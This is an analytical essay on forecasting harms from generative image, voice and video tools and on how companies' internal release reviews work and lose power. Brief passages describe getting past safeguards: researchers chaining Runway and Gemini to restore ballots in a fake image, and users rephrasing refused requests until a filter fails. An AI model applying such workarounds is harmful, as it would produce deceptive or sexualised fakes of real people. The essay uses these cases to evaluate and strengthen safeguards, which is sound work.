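One news consumer wrote about a fictional company, PhotoMorph, whose tool lets people alter pictures of others. After some months, victims around the world put pressure on the company, and it proposes a safeguard that would require users to supply a photo ID so that they could alter only their own images. The news consumer wrote this more than two years before people used Grok to undress strangers in photos.

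The method can't show how likely a story is to come true. The organisers asked only for harms and told participants beforehand that generative AI had problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. Unsurprisingly, participants then worried about the quality of the media in nearly every story. The researchers' categories of harm did not include sexual imagery, presumably because the task was about news. An assessor who borrows the method should ask about the actual tool and ask for good uses as well.

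A language model can also write the stories. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used one to describe harms from generative AI in the United States of 2029. In a follow-up, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), the model then rewrote its story as if a new law were in force, such as one requiring publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-written articles. This is an easy way to look for gaps in a proposed rule, but it does not show how common a harm would be, because a model told to describe a harm will do so however unlikely the harm is.

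People who plan to use a tool for questionable purposes know things that neither experts nor the public do. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that journalists, fact-checkers and others who defend against political fakes expected AI to be used for hidden deception. Political consultants, influencers and other creators mostly made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone, since deceiving people could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. For example, NPR (2024) reported that the Indonesian party Golkar had an AI version of the dictator Suharto endorse its candidates. Suharto died in 2008, and few viewers can have thought he was still alive. Anyone assessing a video generator should therefore interview campaign consultants as well as fact-checkers.

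### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A photo editor receives 5 million requests a day, and in 1% of them, or 50,000, users ask for a sexualised image of a real person. The tool makes 1,000 harmful images a day if its safeguards fail on 2% of these requests, and 25,000 if they fail on half.

| Share of requests that ask for such an image | Safeguards fail 1% of the time | Safeguards fail 2% of the time | Safeguards fail 50% of the time |
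|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 images a day | 100 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 500 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 5,000 | 125,000 |

The number of victims will be smaller than the number of images, because some users will make many pictures of the same person. If the safeguards wrongly refuse 1% of the 4.95 million harmless requests, they will block 49,500 legitimate edits a day, almost as many as the hostile requests they are meant to stop.

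A limited trial is the only one of the four methods that shows what users really ask for, but it will probably underestimate misuse. If one person in 10,000 would use the editor to sexualise someone, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including no such person. People in a trial also know that the developer can identify them, which may deter misuse. Records from an earlier, similar tool are a better guide if the developer has them or another company will share them.

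Red teaming can estimate the failure rate, but less precisely than it may seem. Suppose the developer runs 300 tests and the safeguards stop every one. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass all 300 about one time in 20 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the tool would still make 500 harmful images a day.

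As a rule of thumb, if a tool passes every test, its highest plausible failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests. To show that the editor would make fewer than ten harmful images a day, the developer would need about 15,000 tests without a failure. Published test sets can be much smaller. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), which tests tools that turn a still picture and an instruction into a video, has 392 cases spread over several kinds of harm. That may be enough to compare two models. But if all 392 had tested the photo editor for sexualised images and it had produced none, it could still plausibly make up to about 380 such images a day.

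This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what hostile users will try, but those users can combine products in ways that a test of one product would miss. Researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested whether AI tools would make election fakes between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing false content. When the researchers asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, the tool from the video company Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. A test of Runway alone might have counted that as a success. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did.

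Test results also go out of date. By October, Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. An assessor therefore needs to repeat the tests whenever the safeguards change.

### How imitation can overturn the estimate

The 1% is the least reliable number in the example because people copy each other. After launch, people who had not thought of sexualising a photograph will see others' results and learn which wording works. If the share of such requests rises from 1% to 5%, the number of harmful images rises fivefold, even if the safeguards work as well as before. If the wording that works also spreads, the safeguards will fail more often too.

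In March 2025 the fashion for Ghibli-style pictures spread within days among people who had probably never planned to make one. Abuse can spread in the same way. Grok's pictures appeared in public replies on X, where others could copy them, and outside researchers estimated that millions were sexualised. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites evidence that people made more deepfakes after new tools came out, although some of that increase would have happened anyway as more people learned what AI could do.

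Refusals can also add to the number of requests, because users can rephrase a request the editor has refused and try again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, a persistent user has an even chance of getting the image within 35 attempts. Limiting repeated attempts may therefore protect victims more than a small improvement in the filter would.

An assessor can't predict which trends will catch on, but can check whether the tool's design would help an abusive one spread. The assessor should also consider a high case, in which the share of hostile requests is perhaps ten times what was expected, and find out whether the developer could cope. If not, the developer has a reason to change the design or widen access in stages.

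### Saying what would prove the forecast wrong

Someone who writes that a tool "could be misused" can never be wrong. A forecast is useful for a release decision only if it includes a number, a date and a way to check it. For the invented photo editor, the assessor might write:

| Forecast for the first 30 days | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| At most 1% of requests ask to sexualise a real person | Reviewers find a clearly higher share in a random daily sample of requests |
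| The safeguards fail on at most 2% of those requests | Reviewers find a clearly higher share of failures among the hostile requests in the sample |
| Most victims who report an image get it removed within a day | A victims' helpline records that most wait longer |

People have to check the sample, because if the developer uses the same filter to block images and to count the ones that got through, it will miss the same images both times. Reviewers also can't learn from requests alone whether a picture reached the victim's school, so the developer needs reports from helplines or surveys. The assessor and the developer should agree before launch on what will happen if each forecast turns out to be wrong, because after launch the developer will have users to lose.

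### What developers measure in practice

Developers do some of this work, mainly the part concerning the model's output. On a scale from 0 to 3, Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail developers and outsiders gave about seven topics, including bias, privacy, sensitive content and energy use. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers searched for outside studies that had evaluated something, but gave a developer's release report zero on any topic it left out. The scores also measure how fully people reported a test, not how good the test was.

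Developers and outsiders reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. Developers discussed the work of the people who label data and moderate content in only about 8% of their reports. Reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies worry about offensive output because it harms their reputation. The sample is small, but the interviewees' account fits the pattern in the reports.

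Newer tests, such as *SafeGen-Bench* and the Brennan Center's, still cover only what a tool will make, not how many people will ask for such content.

### Sexual deepfakes: an accurate forecast

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron soon warned of sexual exploitation in a survey on deepfakes and society. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the technology, calls it one of the first major surveys on the subject. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornographic. On the pornographic sites it examined, all the victims were women. The true share of pornography may have been lower, because Deeptrace counted only videos it could find, and pornography is easier to find than a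 fake sent privately.

In June 2019 the maker of DeepNude, an app that altered photographs of women to make them look naked, withdrew it within days after it became widely known, saying that too many people would misuse it. Copies continued to circulate. By then, anyone assessing an image tool had good reason to consider sexual images of women first among its possible harms.

Later evidence, including the ten-country survey on intimate imagery, supports the forecast. Forecasters had more trouble predicting the number of victims, because it depended on how cheap and easy to use the tools became and whether popular platforms would include them.

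### Voice fraud: the right danger, but no reliable total

In 2017 Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, announced software that could imitate a person's voice from a minute of recordings. The company warned that people could use such software for fraud and that recordings would become weaker evidence. It argued that releasing the technology would make everyone aware of the danger.

In 2019, criminals phoned the head of a British energy company in what sounded like the voice of his boss at the German parent company, and persuaded him to transfer €220,000. The company's insurer believed the criminals had used AI, though nobody published proof. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission warned families about callers who used cloned voices to pose as relatives in trouble.

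The warnings were therefore right about the danger, but the total cost is still unclear. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2024, according to the commission, but it didn't say how much of that involved cloned voices. Victims may not know whether the voice was synthetic, and many never report the fraud. Nobody could use those figures to check a forecast that cloned voices would cause, say, $500 million of losses by 2024.

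### Elections: a warning that mostly missed

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse.

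In the most famous incident of 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received a call in January in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. The call cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make, but nothing similar followed on that scale, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

After the elections, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI use worldwide collected by the magazine Wired. They judged that 39 were meant to deceive, and Reason reported that each of those would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to produce without AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with their emphasis on why people want false content, and noted in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people often share things as a social signal. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. Simon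 and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that older sources of influence had mattered more than AI.

These studies are strong evidence against a catastrophe but weaker evidence against small or local effects. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* notes that, a few months before the US presidential election, four of the databases tracking such content each held fewer than 100 examples, far fewer than actually existed. A fake that circulated in private messages before a mayoral election could easily be missing from all of them.

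The US midterms of November 2026 were a harder test because campaigns used AI far more. According to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), that spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) found that many of the ads did not disclose the use of AI.

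A month before the vote, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the old warning about AI disinformation. The Republicans, who ran more AI ads, then lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded that the ads had not worked. The results fit that conclusion but can't prove it, since Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. A prediction that the side with more AI ads would win would still have been wrong.

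Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict, which makes a good forecast look wrong. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections by the 2024 vote, and federal regulators banned cloned voices in robocalls soon after the Biden call. But the state laws do not seem to have limited campaigns' general use of AI much. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran AI detectors on the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. Candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less AI overall, though they used modestly less in federal races. Since most of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, the study does not show whether they deterred the worst fakes.

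Cost helps explain why forecasters did better on sexual deepfakes than on elections. A political campaign could always afford a few hundred dollars for a video editor, so AI gave it little new power to deceive. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate would rarely pay an editor and may never have found one willing to do it, but a free tool removes both obstacles. A candidate also has staff and reporters to expose a fake, while the classmate usually doesn't. An assessor should therefore ask who would gain the ability to cause harm, and whether the victim would have the means to expose a fake.

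### Foresight without action

With sexual images, developers mainly failed to act on what people already knew. Those who released image editors in 2025 did so after years of warnings and many known victims. A rough high estimate like the one in the calculation would have shown them that the number of users misusing their tool might be very large, although they could fairly say that nobody had told them how many to expect. Lyrebird similarly warned about fraud and went ahead.

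Forecasters correctly expected election campaigns to use AI, but many overestimated how much a fake would change people's votes. Mistakes like this also matter, because lawmakers could not give other victims the attention they gave to election deepfakes.

Better prediction would not have helped much with the first kind of failure, because a developer that already expects a harm needs a reason to prevent it, and another list of harms does not give it one.

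### Effects that remain hard to predict

The effect of fakes on trust in genuine evidence is difficult to measure even afterwards. Guilty people can benefit by calling real recordings fake, which Chesney and Citron named the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had faked a photograph of a crowd, although thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024). One researcher told NPR that, amid that year's unreliable information, "people just started to give up" on telling what was true. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported similar fears before the midterms, and *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) says election officials share them.

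In experiments, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support when the report was in writing but had little effect when there was a video. They collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before convincing video generators were widely available, so people may trust video less now. Trust also depends on all the tools in use, and no assessor can work out how much one more generator would change it.

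Predictions about creative work have a poor record. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. They put the chance at only about 8% for graphic designers, largely because they thought creativity would be hard to automate. A decade later, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied a large online marketplace for freelancers in *Who Is AI Replacing?* They found that after image generators arrived, postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to manual work that AI was less likely to affect. Designers haven't disappeared, so the 2013 forecast may yet prove right about the occupation as a whole, but it didn't predict this fall in freelance postings.

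The marketplace study also can't show how many clients made pictures themselves that they would never have paid for, or how many designers earned more by working faster. For these slower effects, a developer can at least fund a survey of illustrators' commissions and prices before launch and repeat it every year. Without the first survey, nobody will be able to tell how much has changed since launch.

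## Setting up a release review inside a company

A forecast of harm can change a launch only if someone can act on it in time. Inside a company, that is the job of the release review, in which a developer examines its own product before launch. Reviewers see a tool long before a regulator does and can question the people who built it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. How much they can achieve depends on when they get involved, who they are, whom they report to, whether they can block a launch, who can overrule them and what they write down.

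### When the review starts and who takes part

It is safer to hold two reviews, a short one of the proposal and a full one of a working version before anyone announces a launch date. If reviewers read the first written proposal for a photo editor, they can ask why it should accept pictures of strangers at all. If they first see the editor a week before launch, they can ask for a stronger filter, but hardly for a different product. The later review is still needed because proposals change, and the company may release something quite unlike what the early review approved.

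Large companies have too many launches to put each one before a panel, so they sort them first. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) explains that employees answer a few factual questions about a planned product, and software then assigns its requirements. Factual questions suit this purpose because a team in a hurry can easily persuade itself that its product is low-risk, but would find it harder to give a wrong answer to a question such as "Can users upload a photograph of someone else?"

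The panel for a generative media tool needs an engineer who knows the model, a lawyer, someone who has handled complaints about abuse, and outsiders who know the likely victims. Microsoft did something similar for Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, by having more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluate it before release. Microsoft's case study of two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, mentions no comparable group of illustrators or victims of deepfakes.

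### Who can stop a launch

Reviewers should report to someone who loses nothing when a launch is delayed. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April 2026, instead has the Chief AI Officer, or a director under that officer, decide whether the company's most advanced models are safe enough to release. Meta created the Chief AI Officer post in 2025 and gave it to the head of the laboratory that builds the models. Such a person understands the technology and can order a fix at once, but also has a lot to lose from a delay.

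OpenAI reviews releases at several levels. An internal group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Above them is the Safety and Security Committee, made up of four board members of the non-profit that controls the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), part of the deal that let OpenAI restructure its business, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board, and OpenAI must notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority.

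The committee has strong formal power to block releases. But its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential, O'Brien reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with a critic of the restructuring, concludes that the committee has real power but may lack the will to use it. The committee also depends on management for information. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major" releases, so the committee might never hear about an image feature they considered minor.

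There is a reasonable case for letting reviewers only advise. A reviewer with a veto may use it too readily, because nobody blames reviewers for the lost benefits of a product that never came out. Designers may also hide problems from someone who can end their project. But advice is easy to ignore when a launch date is close. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers delay a launch and let one named executive overrule them in writing, with a copy to the board. An executive who had to sign such a decision would probably prefer to fix the problem in most cases.

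The written record should include the original launch plan with its date, the reviewers' forecasts and requests, the product team's answers, and the name of the person who decided. The reviewers' text should reach the decision-maker unedited. The record also protects the reviewers, because executives cannot later claim that nobody warned them.

### What the companies' reviews cover

Each of the four companies has at least one procedure that can detect some social effects of media, and another that covers only severe or catastrophic risks.

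| Company | Can cover some social effects of media | Covers only severe or catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Reviews of "sensitive uses" and of generative AI products | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Google | Product reviews against its content policies | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | Company-wide Risk Review for privacy, safety and security | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
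| OpenAI | Tests against its usage policies; the board committee's general oversight | Preparedness Framework |

Microsoft comes closest to reviewing social effects directly. Its Sensitive Uses team examines a product if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria are broad enough to cover a humiliating picture of a stranger. The team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, more than 450 of them in the year to June 2026. According to the news site DIGIT, 77% of its cases in 2024 concerned generative AI, including voice features in the Copilot assistant. A council of senior executives oversees the wider programme every quarter.

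In practice, a review can have a narrower scope. For the two image generators, Microsoft's developers concentrated on explicit violence, nudity and child safety rather than fraud. They found, for example, that a request for people on a trampoline might produce pictures of children, so they made the filter stricter even though it would then block some harmless pictures.

A forum at Google's DeepMind laboratory approves new models, while central risk experts and several other forums review applications, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026). Google's content policies cover topics such as child safety and sexual content, and one of its red teams completed over 350 exercises in 2025 across text, audio, images and video. The Frontier Safety Framework also includes harmful manipulation, but this refers to models manipulating the people talking to them. It probably doesn't cover a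 user who makes a fake video to manipulate someone else.

Meta's Risk Review applies to all new launches, so it could catch the misuse of a stranger's photograph. The Scaling Framework covers only chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta promises to publish a report with each frontier release, giving the test results and the reasons for its decision, but only for those dangers. The same kind of report would work well for intimate imagery or voice fraud.

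OpenAI narrowed its formal review, then partly widened it. In April 2025 it dropped mass manipulation from its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025) and left the problem to its usage rules and monitoring. In May 2026 it published a second framework, which covers harmful manipulation, to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI lists this risk, which is probably why OpenAI included it again. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee's responsibilities extend well beyond catastrophe to effects on users' mental health.

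Slow effects, such as illustrators losing work, fit badly into all of these procedures.

### What people who do this work report

Company documents describe how a review should work. Researchers have mostly interviewed reviewers and their colleagues to learn how much influence reviewers have from day to day.

In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in 19 organisations. The work often began only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Some people did it on top of their official jobs, and employers tended to give little credit for preventing harm when they measured performance.

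Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of staff trying to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. These employees struggled to get attention for ethical problems because their colleagues were focused on launches. Companies also rewarded measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships through which ethics staff learned about products. Anyone who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

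The interviews for both studies took place before companies began racing to release generative AI. *It's about power* (2023), by David Widder and colleagues, covered a wider range of workplaces, with 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees. Even software engineers in a fairly strong position often felt unable to resolve their ethical concerns, partly because they could not afford to lose their jobs.

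Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers more recently and found that incentives were still a problem. Wesley Deng, Solon Barocas and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 computing researchers in industry about the social effects of their work, designed an assessment form with them and 16 other specialists, and tested it with 15 research interns. Their trial can show whether people find such a form usable, but not whether a company will delay a product because of the answers.

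All these samples are small, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The researchers also could not check most accounts against company records. Still, several teams independently found that employers reward launches and that objecting to a launch is risky. A company can reduce both problems by making the review a fixed stage of every launch schedule, so that raising objections is part of the reviewer's job. It can also judge product managers partly on harms found after release.

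### Stanford's review: money withheld until researchers respond

The best measurements of a review with real power over projects come from Stanford, where the Ethics and Society Review withholds grant money until researchers complete it. Applicants describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines then clears the project or asks for a further response.

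*Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, evaluates the panel's first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals from an AI grant programme, 35 of them for small grants. It sent back ten of those 35 for more work and eventually cleared every project. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all 26 were willing to go through it again.

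These answers are encouraging, but they are not strong evidence that the projects changed. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. "Influenced" might mean a new research plan or one extra paragraph. The people who created the review also ran the survey, and researchers who have just received a grant have reason to be polite about the panel. They may also misremember what they would otherwise have done.

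A company's reviewers would also face more resistance. Stanford's researchers had no rival about to release the same project, and the university lost no sales while they revised their plans. The panel asked its questions before the researchers received funding, and a company could usefully copy this by releasing a product's marketing budget or server capacity only after the team has answered its reviewers.

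### How reviews lose their power

Competition can weaken a review even when the company keeps it. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google planned a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of AI products. In March, two reviewers tried to stop the release of Google's chatbot Bard, which they thought made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The newspaper reported that the head of their group had changed their assessment to play down the risks. She said that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to say whether a launch should go ahead. Google released Bard that month as an experiment. In both accounts, the reviewers could not block the launch, and their superior could change their assessment.

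OpenAI said in April 2025 that under its rules it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). The rule has some logic, since withholding a tool protects fewer people once they can get the same thing elsewhere, but if every developer adopts it, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

Reorganisation can also make a review harder to rely on. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that its specialists report to the head of safety. By then the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after one of its models came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is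 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new rules may well be stricter, but outsiders will find it harder to hold a company to its promises if it changes the rules and the people who apply them at the same time.

Product teams at Meta used to need approval from risk assessors before they could send an update to billions of users. In 2025 Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). A team now fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision that lists the risks and the required safeguards. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides which ones.

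Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed it was also considering automating decisions about youth safety, AI safety, violent content and falsehoods. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a report that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches, which would be a more serious loss than having software fill in forms.

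Meta has since confirmed the general direction. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI usually does a first pass while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. This is attractive because Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. If software decided 90% of them, people would have about 180 left and could examine each far more closely.

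That would be an improvement only if the right 180 reached them. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta says that privacy is a core part of engineers' performance evaluations and that senior experts handle new products its existing requirements do not cover. But a team that adds photo editing to an existing chatbot may see it as an ordinary update. Reviewers should decide which products get a human review, or the choice should follow a rule that the team cannot interpret for itself.

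Meta's European headquarters in Ireland was to keep making decisions about products and data for EU users. The internal announcement suggests that legal duties such as those in the Digital Services Act (DSA) can keep a company from cutting back human review.

Outside boards have a different weakness. Their members can threaten to resign, but they can carry out that threat only once, and doing so leaves the company with fewer critics inside. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018 and the next year followed its advice not to put facial recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. It paused the project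 within days amid public criticism, and nine board members resigned. The publicity may have helped to stop the drones.

### How an outsider can recognise a review with authority

Companies often publish how many reviews they have completed. Microsoft's figure of nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year shows that the procedure is used often, but it shows little about reviewers' power, because a process that approved everything could produce the same number.

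| Easy to show | Better evidence of authority |
|---|---|
| The number of completed reviews | The number of launches that reviewers delayed, changed or stopped, with examples |
| A policy that lets reviewers halt a release | A case in which they halted one that executives wanted |
| A summary of risks approved by management | The reviewers' original text, at least in the hands of an independent auditor |
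| A list of distinguished outside advisers | A rule that their objection delays the launch until a named executive answers it |
| A promise that staff may raise concerns | Reviewers who objected to a launch and kept their posts and powers |

Microsoft said in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Such refusals alone do not show that a company's review of social effects is working, since a company may also turn down a project because it would lose money.

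An auditor with access to the files could choose ten recent launches at random, along with several products the company abandoned. For each, the auditor would compare the first dated plan with the final outcome and find out who requested each change. If reviewers had asked for costly changes and product teams had always refused, the review would have little authority in practice, even if the policy granted it more. If the files contained no costly requests, the auditor should interview former reviewers in private to find out whether they had seen no serious problems or had learned not to mention them.

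## Whether internal review has changed releases of image, voice and video tools

Few outsiders see a company's review files, so most have to judge whether reviewers changed a release from announcements, leaks and the products themselves. This evidence can make internal review seem either more or less influential than it was.

### The problem of proof

If reviewers persuade a company to drop a voice cloner before announcing it, nobody outside the company will know. The public record consists mostly of launches that went ahead, so it probably understates how often reviewers stop a product.

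Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their caution. A video generator may be too slow, expensive or unreliable to sell, but a company that says it is withholding the tool for safety looks responsible and makes the tool sound powerful. In October 2024 OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said the company had not yet released its video generator, Sora, because it needed to improve the model, get safety and impersonation right, and obtain more computing power. Any one of these reasons might have been enough to delay the launch.

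Even a real delay may only postpone the harm. If a developer holds a tool back for nine months and then releases it unchanged, the delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare.

Good evidence that a review changed a release would have four parts:

- a dated record of what the company planned to release before the review;
- a recommendation for a specific change, which reviewers made before the decision;
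- a release that differs from the plan in that way;
- no other reason, such as cost, quality or a new law, that would have been enough by itself.

No case below has all four, mainly because companies almost never publish their reviewers' recommendations. In several cases, the only people known to have raised a concern are the researchers who built the tool. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement of how likely the developer would have been to release something different without internal review.

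| Tool | Known advice or stated concern | First release | What became of the limits | Evidence that review changed the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text), February 2019 | OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation and spam | The smallest of four versions | OpenAI released the full model after nine months | Fairly good, for a delay |
| Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice, February 2021 | Reviewers worried about impersonation | Approved customers only, with the speaker's recorded consent | Microsoft kept them when it added faster cloning in 2023 | Good |
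| OpenAI's DALL-E 2, April 2022 | An outside tester doubted that it should depict people | A few hundred users, with limits on realistic faces | OpenAI lifted most of them within six months | Fairly good for the limits, but the tester's stronger advice failed |
| Google's Imagen, May 2022 | Its researchers cited misuse and offensive training data | A paper and sample pictures | Google opened it to the public in stages by February 2024 | Fairly good, for a delay |
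| Meta's Voicebox, June 2023 | Meta cited misuse | A paper and sample recordings | Meta opened a demonstration of a successor, with safeguards, in December 2023 | Moderate |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, March 2024 | OpenAI cited impersonation, especially in an election year | A small group of partners | At the end of 2025 OpenAI offered a similar feature, to selected customers only | Fairly good |
| OpenAI's Sora, February 2024 | OpenAI cited deception and misuse of people's likenesses | Testers and selected artists | Paying subscribers got it in December 2024, but most could not upload pictures of people | Weak for the delay, moderate for the upload limit |
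| OpenAI's Sora 2, September 2025 | The same | By invitation, with no uploads of realistic people | OpenAI closed the app in April 2026 | Moderate |
| Grok's image editing on X, December 2025 | Staff reportedly warned of sexual images of children and celebrities | Open to every account | X added limits in January 2026, after a public outcry | None |

### GPT-2, the precedent

GPT-2, a text model, made staged release a familiar idea. OpenAI had published the model's predecessor in full in 2018. In February 2019 it released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, saying that people could misuse the larger ones. The second followed in May, the third in August and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

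Concern about misuse probably delayed the release of GPT-2. OpenAI's earlier practice suggests it would otherwise have published the model sooner, and it had no obvious commercial reason to wait because it was not selling GPT-2. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. The announcement did bring OpenAI a lot of attention, but it could have had that attention and still published the model a week later.

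The nine-month delay provided less protection than its length suggests, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. During the delay, OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. These results did not change OpenAI's final decision to release the full model.

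### Voices: limits that lasted

Companies use Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice to build a synthetic copy of a particular speaker's voice. When Microsoft put it on general sale in February 2021, customers had to apply and explain their purpose. The speaker had to record a statement of consent, which Microsoft compared with the other recordings to check that the voices matched. In June 2022 Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, wrote that the company's review, including its Sensitive Uses process, had led it to adopt these controls.

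This is the clearest public statement that a review produced a lasting limit on a generative media tool. Crampton was describing the work of her own department, though, and Microsoft has not published what the product team originally wanted. The limits also lost Microsoft few sales at first, since most customers were businesses that paid an actor to record hundreds of sentences. In 2023 Microsoft introduced a version that could copy a voice from about a minute of speech. This made impersonation much easier and meant that the limits gave up more sales, but Microsoft still required both an application and recorded consent.

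Meta's Voicebox could imitate a speaker from a two-second sample. In June 2023 Meta published a paper and some recordings but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse. Research laboratories often publish a paper without a product, but in the same month Meta released MusicGen, which generates music, with its weights. Meta's caution about Voicebox therefore seems to have been specific to voices.

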